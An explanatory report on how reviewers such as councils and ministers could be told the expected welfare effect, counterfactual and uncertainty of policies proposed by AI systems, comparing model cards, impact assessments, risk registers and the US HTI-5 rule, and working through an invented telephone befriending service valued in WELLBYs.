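# Reporting the uncertainty and expected welfare effects of interventions proposed by AI systems

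## What a reviewer needs to know about an AI's proposal

An AI-proposed intervention is a policy, programme or treatment that an AI system suggests and that people must then approve, amend or reject. The term "intervention" comes from evaluation. In the *Magenta Book*, the UK government's official guidance on evaluating public programmes, it covers anything a government does to bring about a change. Here it also covers treatments, because a hospital considering a new treatment is in much the same position as a government considering a new policy.

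The reviewer is the person or body who has to decide on the proposal, such as a minister, a hospital board or a council committee. Reviewers often have no training in statistics or AI. Their main concern is how the proposal would affect people's welfare. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance British officials follow when they appraise spending, counts everything that affects people's wellbeing towards a proposal's value, including health, justice, the environment and how gains and losses fall on different groups.

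Predicting an outcome is different from proposing how to change it. A system that learns from past pupils to predict which present ones will drop out of school could be right about every pupil and still leave open what anyone should do for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects cases from schools, courts and hospitals that show this difference. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system found weak or null effects on pupils' success, whereas a data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial measured the effect of the advising on students, which an accuracy score for a warning system does not do.

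Proposing an intervention is also different from putting an AI system to work. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a predictive tool is a change of policy because it alters how officials decide. The UK's Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, has published guidance on evaluating the impact of AI tools. This guidance would help a council decide whether to buy a chatbot, but if the chatbot then recommended a bus subsidy, the council would need evidence about the effects of bus subsidies.

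### Where AI systems already propose policy

Some AI projects in lawmaking make proposals, but much of the AI used there does not. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a British tool that sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes and an Italian Senate system that groups similar amendments.

Policy Atlas is a tool from Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. A user describes a policy problem, and the tool searches academic and policy documents, screens them, extracts their findings and scores the strength of the evidence. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, about 100 people in UK government departments had piloted it by September 2026, running more than 1,000 searches. Nesta had spent two years comparing about 30 obesity policies by impact, cost and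 quality of evidence, and built the tool to see whether any policy team could make such a comparison much faster.

The pilots and the interviews around them are the best evidence available on what reviewers ask for. Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, reports that officials wanted an organised set of options, closer to a comparative blueprint than to a page of search results. Each option would come with its design, the strength of the evidence, outcomes, costs, risks, what it would take to implement, and whether it would transfer to the UK. One user at the Department of Health and Social Care said that the tool had saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This is only one user's remark, but it fits the tool's function, which is to find and arrange evidence. Nesta still planned to build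 full appraisal of options.

Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes an early version of the tool in which a language model rated evidence out of five stars. The ratings were inconsistent across types of document, and users could not see how the tool arrived at them. The tool now shows the type of evidence separately from the score, along with the model's explanation of how it classified the evidence, so that users can challenge the classification.

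In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft federal regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. One attendee at a demonstration the month before recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The presenter typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, although one staff member remembered that the regulatory text itself was missing. The department's general counsel said at a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules need only be "good enough". One employee got the impression that the staff's job would be to proofread.

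Proofreading may not satisfy the law. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, points out that a US agency must weigh the relevant factors, answer public comments and defend any model it relied on. Ascher argues that an agency cannot do this by rubber-stamping a machine's draft, but concedes that no court has tested the argument. A challenger would also need to know which rules AI helped write. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that US agencies are now using AI to write regulations without acknowledging it in specific cases.

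RAND, an American research institute, tried a more experimental approach, which the decision scientist John Hollywood describes in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). Researchers had a language model draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. Their prompts also described simulated stakeholders, each with particular concerns, who assessed the draft and suggested changes. The model accepted the changes that better met the requirements overall, wrote a new draft and repeated the process. The method imitates metaheuristics, algorithms that search for a good solution through small improvements. The resulting draft was more detailed and followed the evidence more closely than one from a single request. RAND published the case study as *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025). Hollywood considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion. That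 seems right, since a draft can satisfy every simulated stakeholder without anyone having estimated how much crime it would prevent.

### An invented case, and what its forecast means

None of these projects has yet given a reviewer a single recommended option with a forecast of its effect on welfare, so the example here is invented. Suppose an AI system compares ten options for a city and recommends a year of telephone befriending for 2,000 isolated older residents, at a cost of £3 million, or £1,500 a person. It forecasts a gain of 0.30 points in life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10, with an 80% interval of 0.00 to 0.60. An 80% interval should contain the true value 80% of the time.

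The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and the counterfactual, which is what would happen without it. This may differ from the change from before the intervention to after it. Some isolated residents would find company without a telephone service, and others would fall ill and grow unhappier. If life satisfaction would otherwise fall over the year, a service that held it steady would have done some good. Without the intervention, people would usually still do something about the problem. Liu and colleagues borrow the idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual" from Johnson and Zhang (2022). An office without a predictive model would still rank people by hand, using rules and categories. For the befriending service, the comparison is with whatever the city already does for these residents.

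Nobody can observe the same residents both with the service and without it, so evaluators look for a stand-in. *Test and Learn*, the UK government guidance that accompanies the Magenta Book, describes this as a group or a period that the intervention did not affect. A reviewer deciding in advance has less information than an evaluator, because neither the year with the calls nor the year without them has happened yet. The figure of 0.30 therefore depends on a forecast of residents' lives in each case, and an error in either forecast directly affects the result.

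The figure is also an expected value, which is an average over the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. Say that a job scheme has a 70% chance of putting 100 people into work and a 30% chance of costing 50 people their jobs. Its expected value is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 jobs,

although 55 is not one of the things that can happen. A scheme certain to create 55 jobs has the same expected value, and plenty of reviewers would prefer it. So the expected welfare effect of a proposal, its average change in people's welfare against the counterfactual, is a sensible place to begin and a poor place to stop. In the befriending case there is a second average inside the first, this one over people. A gain of 0.30 could mean a small lift for every resident, or 3 points for one resident in ten and nothing for the rest.

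Forecasts of a policy's benefits went wrong long before AI systems made any. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales that began in 2014. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Gilbert thinks the failure was predictable because the contracts paid private companies by results, yet data on reoffending take two years to arrive and cannot be traced to any one provider. A reviewer with no statistical training could have questioned the assumption that payment by results would work if it had been written beside the £10.4 billion forecast.

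### The model, the proposal and how sure anyone is

Reviewers can easily confuse three questions: whether the AI model is good, whether its proposal is good, and how sure anyone can be about either.

Benchmarks and tests provide evidence about the quality of the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examines how well language models handle policy documents, and *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for generating recommendations from the conclusions of reports. Good results on such tests are a reason to read a model's proposal with more interest, but they do not show whether befriending works. A weak model may well propose a good idea.

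A proposal depends partly on choices made outside the model. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy compared four ways of finding themes in 63 United Nations documents, an experiment that Leam (2026) presents in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*. Their most automated method returned 57 overlapping themes, which they cut to nine using their own criteria. They conclude that a better model would not settle who writes such criteria or who is accountable for the result. In the befriending case, someone or something set the list of ten options, and if all ten were poor, even an excellent model choosing among them would recommend a poor one.

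To judge a proposal, a reviewer has to judge its assumptions, because a proposal can follow every step of an approved method and still rest on a guess. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews departments' impact assessments for new regulations, has tried using AI in this work. It found that the tools could check whether an assessment had followed the Green Book's method, but could not judge whether its assumptions were defensible in the actual policy context. Models have improved a good deal since those trials, so the second finding may not last, but the distinction between method and assumptions is still useful.

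Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), observes that the plausibility of a model's text is only loosely related to its accuracy, and that readers may defer to a polished answer, a habit known as automation bias. Ascher suggests asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because every run draws on the same training data and can repeat the same mistake. Confidence in the model can also differ widely from confidence in the proposal. A model's answers to thousands of test questions may give a fairly precise estimate of its average performance, but the befriending forecast concerns one service in one city over a year that has not happened yet. The interval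 of 0.00 to 0.60 is the AI system's own estimate of its uncertainty about that forecast, and whether to believe it depends on how often the system's earlier intervals contained the true value.

### The missing document

Ascher proposes that agencies should not use language models when checking the output would take as much effort as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a regulation is consistent with one court case, but a claim that it is consistent with all relevant precedent is much harder to check. A forecast of 0.30 points with no supporting information is similarly hard to check, because the reviewer must either trust it or redo the analysis. If the document also gives the counterfactual, the studies behind the estimate, the main assumptions and the prompts given to the model, the reviewer can check each of these separately.

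There appears to be no standard format or settled name for a document that tells reviewers what they need to know about an AI's proposal, so this report calls it an "intervention report". Existing guidance mostly covers how people should conduct themselves when using AI. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends that a named person answer for each decision to which a model contributed, and that officials disclose more about their use of AI the more it shaped the substance of a policy. Officials could follow both recommendations and still not tell a reviewer how large an effect to expect. Nesta regards the lack of shared standards for evaluating AI policy tools as a problem for the whole field, but its concern is with the tools rather than the proposals they produce.

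The parts of an intervention report therefore have to come from other kinds of reports. Drug regulators, government economists and people who pool the results of many studies have had to set out uncertain benefits and harms for someone else to decide on. Closer examples are the documents that already accompany AI systems and public projects, chiefly impact assessments, risk registers and model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits.

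## What model cards, impact assessments and risk registers record

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers were then releasing trained models with little information on what each was for or which people it served badly. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: basic details, intended use, the factors likely to change performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. One of the paper's two example cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card breaks down the model's errors by age and sex, and shows that it too often judged older men to be smiling when they were not.

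The developer writes the card, usually when releasing the model, and revises it for new versions. Almost everything in it concerns the model. The smile detector's card gives error rates, and the format allows developers to report how much such rates vary between tests. The card does not cover whether people benefit from a camera that waits for a smile. This limit was sensible when most models sorted or labelled things, but it suits a model that recommends policies less well. People have to decide whether to adopt the recommendations, and a card written at release cannot describe those the model has not made yet.

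Model cards have since become common, though many contain little detail. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, although someone deciding whether to trust a model would probably want to read about its limitations and evaluation first.

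The largest AI companies now publish "system cards", which cover a model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. The law now requires some of this disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to give technical information to the businesses that build on them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and restrictions on its use. They can include this report in a model card or system card.

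A long system card can report in detail on whether a model deceives its users or helps with dangerous chemistry. Those results help readers decide whether to take the model's advice at all, but they are less useful for judging its forecast for the hypothetical befriending service. A test of the model's earlier forecasts for social programmes would be most useful for that, and few cards, if any, include one.

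### Impact assessments of AI systems

An AI impact assessment describes a use of an AI system. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) connects these assessments with older ones for the environment and human rights. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, an agency planning a dam or a road has to compare it with alternatives, normally including building nothing. AI impact assessments mostly omit this counterfactual.

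Bogucka and colleagues cite a review that found 38 methods of AI impact assessment by 2021. These varied widely in topic and format, dealt mainly with human rights and ethics, and often covered the system's use only briefly. Opinion has since moved towards assessing specific uses, partly because the EU AI Act's legal requirements for a system depend on what people use it for.

Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk uses of AI. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation using the system writes the assessment before first use, updates it when circumstances change and notifies a regulator of the results. The assessment does not have to cover benefits, but it must describe the process in which the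 system will be used, how long and how often the organisation will use it, the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so the earlier one applies to the uses in Article 27. Even then, the duty would probably not cover a tool that only suggests policies to a council, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not advice on which services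 to fund.

For several years, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and to publish the result. Officials answer about a hundred questions on the system's design, data and effects, and their answers are scored to place the system at one of four levels. The levels range from brief, reversible effects on people (Level I) to permanent ones (Level IV). Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside peer review and having a human make the final decision.

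The Canadian form comes closer than the EU's list to what a reviewer of a proposal needs. Officials describe the benefits they expect and the consequences of not deploying the system. Their answer about the consequences, however, is a reason for automating rather than an estimate of how people would fare. The level measures how much care a system requires. A system that got disabled people their payments a month sooner might well be rated Level III because the payments matter so much to them, and a system that wrongly cut off those payments might be rated Level III too.

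ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard that offers optional guidance on AI impact assessments. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve and how to document the result. It addresses foreseeable benefits and harms for individuals, groups and society, and includes a sample template.

Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs designed their own template with the people who would have to fill it in. They started with passages from the EU AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI inside organisations. Two compliance experts helped sort the passages into a first version. Then 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts critiqued the template in small groups, in half-hour sessions, and by the fifth version the sessions revealed no significant new problems. The template has a separate section for benefits,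 alongside the risks and the measures against them.

The researchers tested the template by completing it for an AI companion meant to improve meetings. They showed the resulting report, along with a baseline report that had the usual structure, to 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts. The participants found the new report more complete and broader in the impacts it covered, but they rated both reports as highly adaptable to other uses. The study was small, all the practitioners worked for one company, and their opinions of the report may not predict whether anyone makes better decisions with it. The team later made a shorter card and tested it on readers. A "benefits" section is an improvement on the EU's list, but an author can complete it by writing only "saves time".

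The design of such a form seems to affect its readers. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and Heidari (2023) in which students played roles in an organisation and worked with one of three templates. The template influenced how they perceived the risks and whom they held responsible for possible harm. The participants were students rather than officials, but a form with room only for harms probably leaves its readers with an unbalanced view of a proposal.

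### Risk registers and their scores

Risk registers come from engineering and project management and are much older than model cards or AI impact assessments. Each line describes one hazard, typically with columns for the cause, the likelihood, the severity, the person responsible, the planned mitigation, and the likelihood and severity expected after that mitigation. The project manager opens the register during planning and revises it until the project ends, whereas a model card or impact assessment may go unchanged for months.

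Most registers score likelihood and severity, commonly from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. A risk matrix shows the results as a coloured grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and the highest products in red. The UK government's public *National Risk Register* uses a five-by-five grid with one likelihood band that runs from 5% to 25%. Two risks in that band can differ fivefold in likelihood and still get the same likelihood score.

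The differences compound when severity has bands too. Suppose the register for the invented befriending service gives a likelihood of 3 to anything with a chance from 10% to 30%, and a severity of 3 to any loss from £50,000 to £500,000. One risk is that the telephone supplier goes bankrupt, which has a 10% chance of happening and would cost £60,000. Another is that fraudsters pose as callers and rob residents, with a 25% chance and a loss of £480,000. Each scores 3 × 3 = 9, and both go into the same cell. Their expected losses are

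supplier: 0.10 × £60,000 = £6,000

fraud: 0.25 × £480,000 = £120,000,

so the fraud is twenty times as serious as the bankruptcy.

The scores can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose there is a 40% chance of high turnover among the callers, which would cost £60,000. That chance falls in the next likelihood band, so the turnover scores 4 × 3 = 12 and ranks above the fraud, even though the turnover's expected loss is £24,000, a fifth of the fraud's.

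In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix may rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously. When the more likely hazards tend to be the less severe ones, a matrix can do worse than chance. Cox also noted that rating severity takes judgement, so two people can place the same hazard in different cells, and that a ranking of hazards is a poor guide to spending because it leaves out what each would cost to reduce.

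Registers are still useful. A register gives every hazard an owner, and a project team can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, while a full probabilistic analysis takes much longer. The team can also address much of Cox's criticism by writing its estimated probability and loss next to the score, as in the sums above. It is harder to fix the fact that a register is a list of failures. Some organisations also record opportunities in it, but the benefits expected if the project goes to plan normally appear elsewhere.

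### One model with two proposals

The table compares the documents on the points that matter most for a proposal. The entries describe common practice, but individual documents differ.

| | Model card | AI impact assessment | Risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit described | A trained model | One use of an AI system | One hazard per line |
| Benefits | Intended uses only | In some templates; not on the EU's list | Rarely |
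| Effect size | Test scores, not effects on people | Usually words or an overall level | A severity score |
| Counterfactual | No | Rarely; Canada's form has a question on it | Only with and without mitigation |
| Uncertainty | About test scores, in some cards | Seldom in numbers | A likelihood band |
| Who gains or loses | Accuracy for different groups | Groups at risk of harm; less often those who gain | Seldom |

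A second invented proposal shows what can go unrecorded because of these gaps. The AI system that recommended telephone befriending also suggests saving money by replacing a care worker's weekly visits to another 2,000 older residents of the same city with telephone calls. The calls are the same as in the first proposal, where they bring isolated residents with little other company an expected gain of 0.30 points in life satisfaction. The true expected effect on residents who lose a visitor is a loss of 0.20 points.

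The same model card covers both proposals. The same AI impact assessment probably does too, since the city uses the system in the same way each time, to recommend options to its council. The risk registers could also look alike, with missed calls, fraud and turnover in each. A conscientious official might add loneliness to the register for the second proposal, but registers are for things that happen when a plan goes wrong, and these residents lose their visitors when the plan works as intended.

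Without the intervention, people in the first proposal would have had little company, while those in the second would have had a visit every week. That difference alone would make a reviewer suspicious of the second proposal. The impact assessments that governments write for new regulations would have a good chance of revealing it, because they assess a policy and normally compare it with leaving things as they are. Those assessments, and the tables that drug regulators and finance ministries use, resemble an intervention report more closely than anything written about AI systems does.

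### Using the other documents without copying them

An intervention report could cite the model card by version and date and add a sentence on whatever in the card is relevant to the proposal, without repeating the existing documents. For the invented befriending service, the sentence might be that the developer has published no test of the model's forecasts for social programmes. A reviewer would learn more from that than from 120 attached pages. The version matters because the developer can replace the model between the proposal and the council's vote.

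The report could also refer readers to the AI impact assessment for the oversight and complaints arrangements. It should mention any group that the assessment identified as at risk and that the proposal would affect. For instance, a tool that handles evidence in languages other than English poorly may have missed studies about residents who speak those languages.

The risk register needs more than a reference, because its contents can change the forecast. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the contractor fails halfway through the year, and that residents then get half the benefit. If the 0.30 points assumed a full year of calls, the expected gain is

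0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26 points.

If the 0.30 already allowed for the contractor failing, correcting for that again would count the same risk twice. A reviewer cannot tell whether it did from the register or the forecast alone. The intervention report would therefore have to record whether the forecast includes each risk large enough to matter. This small entry is easy to leave out when one team writes the forecast and another keeps the register.

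### Compulsory model cards in American health software

The United States has tried to make such documents compulsory for software that advises doctors. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions". "Intervention" here refers to the software, such as a program that warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rather than to the antibiotics used as treatment.

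Developers had to supply "source attributes" for each such program, in effect a model card. The California Department of Justice (2026) likens them to a nutrition label. They included the program's intended use, the patients and users it was meant for, its known risks, its training data and how it had been externally validated. A hospital could learn from them whether a sepsis warning had worked on patients like its own. The attributes did not record how treatment affected the patients who set off the warning, a gap they shared with other model cards.

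In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the source attributes in its HTI-5 rule. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed a single source attribute since the first systems with them came into use at the start of 2025. It had also found no evidence of better patient care. The law firm Reed Smith summarised the reason as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background for such information, and had complained that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to provide it. ONC also wanted to encourage innovation and to comply with President Trump's executive order on removing barriers to AI.

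Improvements in patient care would be hard to detect after less than a year of use, and nobody seems to have counted how often clinicians opened the information. The lack of evidence of a benefit is therefore only a weak sign that source attributes did no good. It is a somewhat better sign that clinicians were not pressing for them.

ONC expected the change to save developers between 211 and 1,812 hours a year for each of 232 products. At ONC's assumed rate of $139 an hour, this is about $29,000 to $252,000 a year per product, or $6.8 million to $58.4 million in all. When ONC made the HTI-1 rule, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone. A fifth of that upper forecast would have covered ten years of the highest cost estimate, which is $584 million before discounting. ONC concluded in 2025 that the benefits were not appearing, but it had no measurement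 of them to compare with the forecast.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, objected in a letter in February 2026. Hospitals had told Bonta's office that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and that "proprietary walls" hid important details of the models. Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. The coalition had put its own model cards into 36 health systems. Bonta argued that if some providers found model cards hard to use, the government should improve the cards rather than abandon them. Without them, Bonta added, hospitals would find it harder to comply with federal law against discrimination in health care, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use variables such as race,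 sex or age.

This is good evidence that hospitals want to know more about their software, but weaker evidence that they used source attributes. California began its inquiry in August 2022, more than two years before the first source attributes reached a hospital, and it is easy to call transparency important in a survey. But the letter does suggest that ONC may have looked for the wrong readers. A description of training data is of little use to a nurse in the middle of a shift. It is more useful to the committee that decides whether to buy the software, though the committee might read it only once.

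ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. It removes 14 certification criteria, down from 34 in the proposal, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC gave way to objections about several other criteria, but removed source attributes as planned, along with the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. Hospitals and clinicians had objected that the work of vetting AI would fall on them, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

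When the government stops requiring a document, hospitals that want the information still bear the cost of getting it. Each hospital can demand it in its contracts, and large ones probably will. ONC assumes that developers will put their savings into innovation and will not directly lower their prices, so a small hospital may pay the same price as before and get less information.

### A separate document or extra fields

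After HTI-5, it is reasonable to question whether another document is needed. Adding fields to existing documents would take less work. Those documents already have authors and deadlines, and some have legal force. The EU AI Act provides a precedent by letting an organisation base its fundamental rights assessment of a system on a data protection assessment it has already done.

Extra fields would not work in a model card, because the developer writes the same card for all its customers and cannot fill in the counterfactual for older residents of a particular city. A risk register should have a column for expected loss, which would be easy to add, but a list of hazards is a poor place to record a proposal's benefits. Impact assessments are the best candidates, provided that they assess the proposed policy rather than the AI system. A city that already has to write a business case for a £3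 million service could include the expected effect, the counterfactual, the uncertainty and a note on the AI's part in the work, and would gain little from writing a second document.

A separate document makes more sense where no such assessment exists, or where it comes too late. An AI system might compare ten options in an afternoon, and the council might drop nine of them before anyone starts a business case. The most important decision, which option to keep, would then be the least documented.

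The share of a budget that an intervention report uses up depends mainly on the size of the proposal. If an analyst spends 40 hours on a report for the invented befriending service, at £60 an hour, the report costs £2,400, or 0.08% of the £3 million budget. If the report had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the city from spending £3 million on a service that did nothing, it would save £3,000 on average, slightly more than it cost. The same report on a £20,000 proposal would use up 12% of the budget, so a few lines giving the expected effect, the comparison and the main reason to doubt it would be enough.

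The 40 hours may also shrink, since an AI system that makes a proposal can fill in much of the form. Reading will still take a lot of effort, as it did for the health official who tried Nesta's Policy Atlas. AI systems could add to that effort, because they can write forty pages on every proposal as easily as one page. A strict length limit would protect reviewers better than another list of compulsory fields.

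An intervention report has one advantage over source attributes because its reader must make a decision by a certain date. Nobody has tested whether that is enough to get the report read. A city trying the idea could find out cheaply by recording how often reviewers opened the report and whether they changed anything because of it. ONC had no such figures to cite when it forecast the benefits of source attributes or when it abolished them.

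## Stating an expected effect on human welfare

The most important entry in an intervention report is the expected welfare effect, and an AI system does not always forecast one. For the invented befriending service, it might predict that callers will make 100,000 calls in a year, or that 300 residents will join a lunch club. A reviewer would still have to work out how the calls or lunches affect people's welfare. The report should name the outcome and the counterfactual, and state how large the difference is, how long it lasts and how many people it reaches. It should do this before converting the result into a unit that allows comparison with other proposals.

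The full claim for the befriending service is that a year of calls would raise the life satisfaction of the 2,000 residents by an average of 0.30 points throughout that year, compared with the city's existing services. The UK's Office for National Statistics measures life satisfaction by asking people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

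The words "throughout that year" matter because the benefit would halve if the effect rose steadily from zero in the first week to 0.30 in the last, averaging 0.15. The benefit also depends on how many people the effect applies to. In an illustrative youth programme with 10,000 participants, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) counts the benefit of volunteering only for the 40% expected to finish. In the city example, 0.30 is the average over all 2,000 residents, including those who drop out. If it described only residents who kept taking the calls, and 60% of the 2,000 did, the city would gain 360 points of life satisfaction rather than 600.

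A reviewer can also compare the expected effect with known ones. The Treasury guidance lists a gain of 0.7 points for going from "occasionally" lonely to "hardly ever" lonely, though it warns that the cause is unclear. It puts the loss from unemployment at 0.46 points, apart from lost wages. An average gain of 0.30 points is a lot to expect from telephone calls, since it would be like moving about 43% of the residents from occasional loneliness to hardly any, or undoing two-thirds of that loss from unemployment for every resident.

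### Money values, QALYs and WELLBYs

A money value measures what people would give up to get something. Market prices show this for goods traded in competitive markets. Relief from loneliness has no market price, so analysts have to infer its value from behaviour or ask people what they would pay. House prices, for example, can show what buyers will pay to live near a park. HM Treasury prefers evidence from behaviour in its Green Book because survey answers about what people would pay are often biased or inconsistent. Money is the natural unit for wages and savings in public spending. But prices leave out harm to third parties, and what people would pay for something depends partly on what they can afford.

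A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction, so a treatment that raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years gains one QALY. EQ-5D, a common questionnaire for measuring health, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. QALYs are useful because they combine longer life and better health in one measure, but they miss most of what happens to people outside their health. A lonely person in good health gets the same score as a sociable one unless the loneliness leads to anxiety or depression.

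A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. In principle it covers anything that changes how people rate their lives, including health, companionship, work and noise. It is a poor measure of changes too small or brief to affect the rating, such as a slightly safer road or a single trip to the cinema, and of the value people place on a forest they will never visit. Adding up WELLBYs also assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone.

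Different methods can give quite different values for the same welfare effect, and it may not be obvious which is right. A study for Anglian Water, a British water company, estimated the value to a household of avoiding indoor sewer flooding. At HM Treasury's standard value for a WELLBY, the effect on life satisfaction came to £145,220 per property. When researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce such risks, the answers implied £101,500. For outdoor sewer flooding, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. HM Treasury attributes the difference partly to the life satisfaction method using real floods and the payment questions using imagined ones.

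An AI system could easily add these units together when it should not. If the befriending service relieved depression, residents would gain QALYs and their life satisfaction would rise for the same reason, so adding the two would count the relief twice. The city could still add any doctors' time saved, because that benefits the health service and does not appear in the residents' ratings.

### The befriending service in pounds

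HM Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. The two ends of the range come from different calculations.

The low figure starts from the value of a QALY, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average. The Treasury assumed that a rating of 1 is about as bad as being dead, so a year of full health is worth 7 points, and

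£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023.

The guidance more or less admits that the assumption about death is shaky. One small British study put the point of indifference between living and dying at about 2, which would raise the value of a WELLBY to £11,693.

The high figure comes from research on how life satisfaction changes with income. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. The Treasury divided average earnings of £30,673 by the strength of this relationship, 1.96, and got £15,649. It then rounded the low and high figures and took their midpoint, so £13,000 is a compromise between the two methods.

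The service produces 2,000 × 0.30 = 600 WELLBYs and costs £3 million. Net present social value is monetised social benefits minus monetised social costs, with later years discounted. No discounting is needed here because all the benefits and costs fall in one year.

| Value of a WELLBY | Benefit of 600 WELLBYs | Net of the £3 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £6.0 million | £3.0 million |
| £13,000 | £7.8 million | £4.8 million |
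| £16,000 | £9.6 million | £6.6 million |

The table varies only the price of a WELLBY and holds the forecast fixed at 0.30, though the forecast may be less accurate than any of the prices.

The service looks worthwhile at all three values, but its rank among the ten options may depend on which one is used. Suppose one of the nine options the AI system rejected was an exercise class to prevent falls, which would also cost £3 million and would gain 90 QALYs, worth £6.3 million. Befriending ranks above the class at £13,000 per WELLBY and below it at £10,000. The low value is also the one consistent with the price of a QALY, so there is a reasonable case for using it in this comparison. A reviewer who saw only the £4.8 million would not know that the recommendation depended on the value chosen for a WELLBY.

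A simpler figure, the cost per WELLBY, does not require putting a price on a WELLBY. For this service it is £3 million ÷ 600 = £5,000, which a council can compare with the cost per WELLBY of other ways to help lonely people. The comparison does not show whether any of these options is worth the money.

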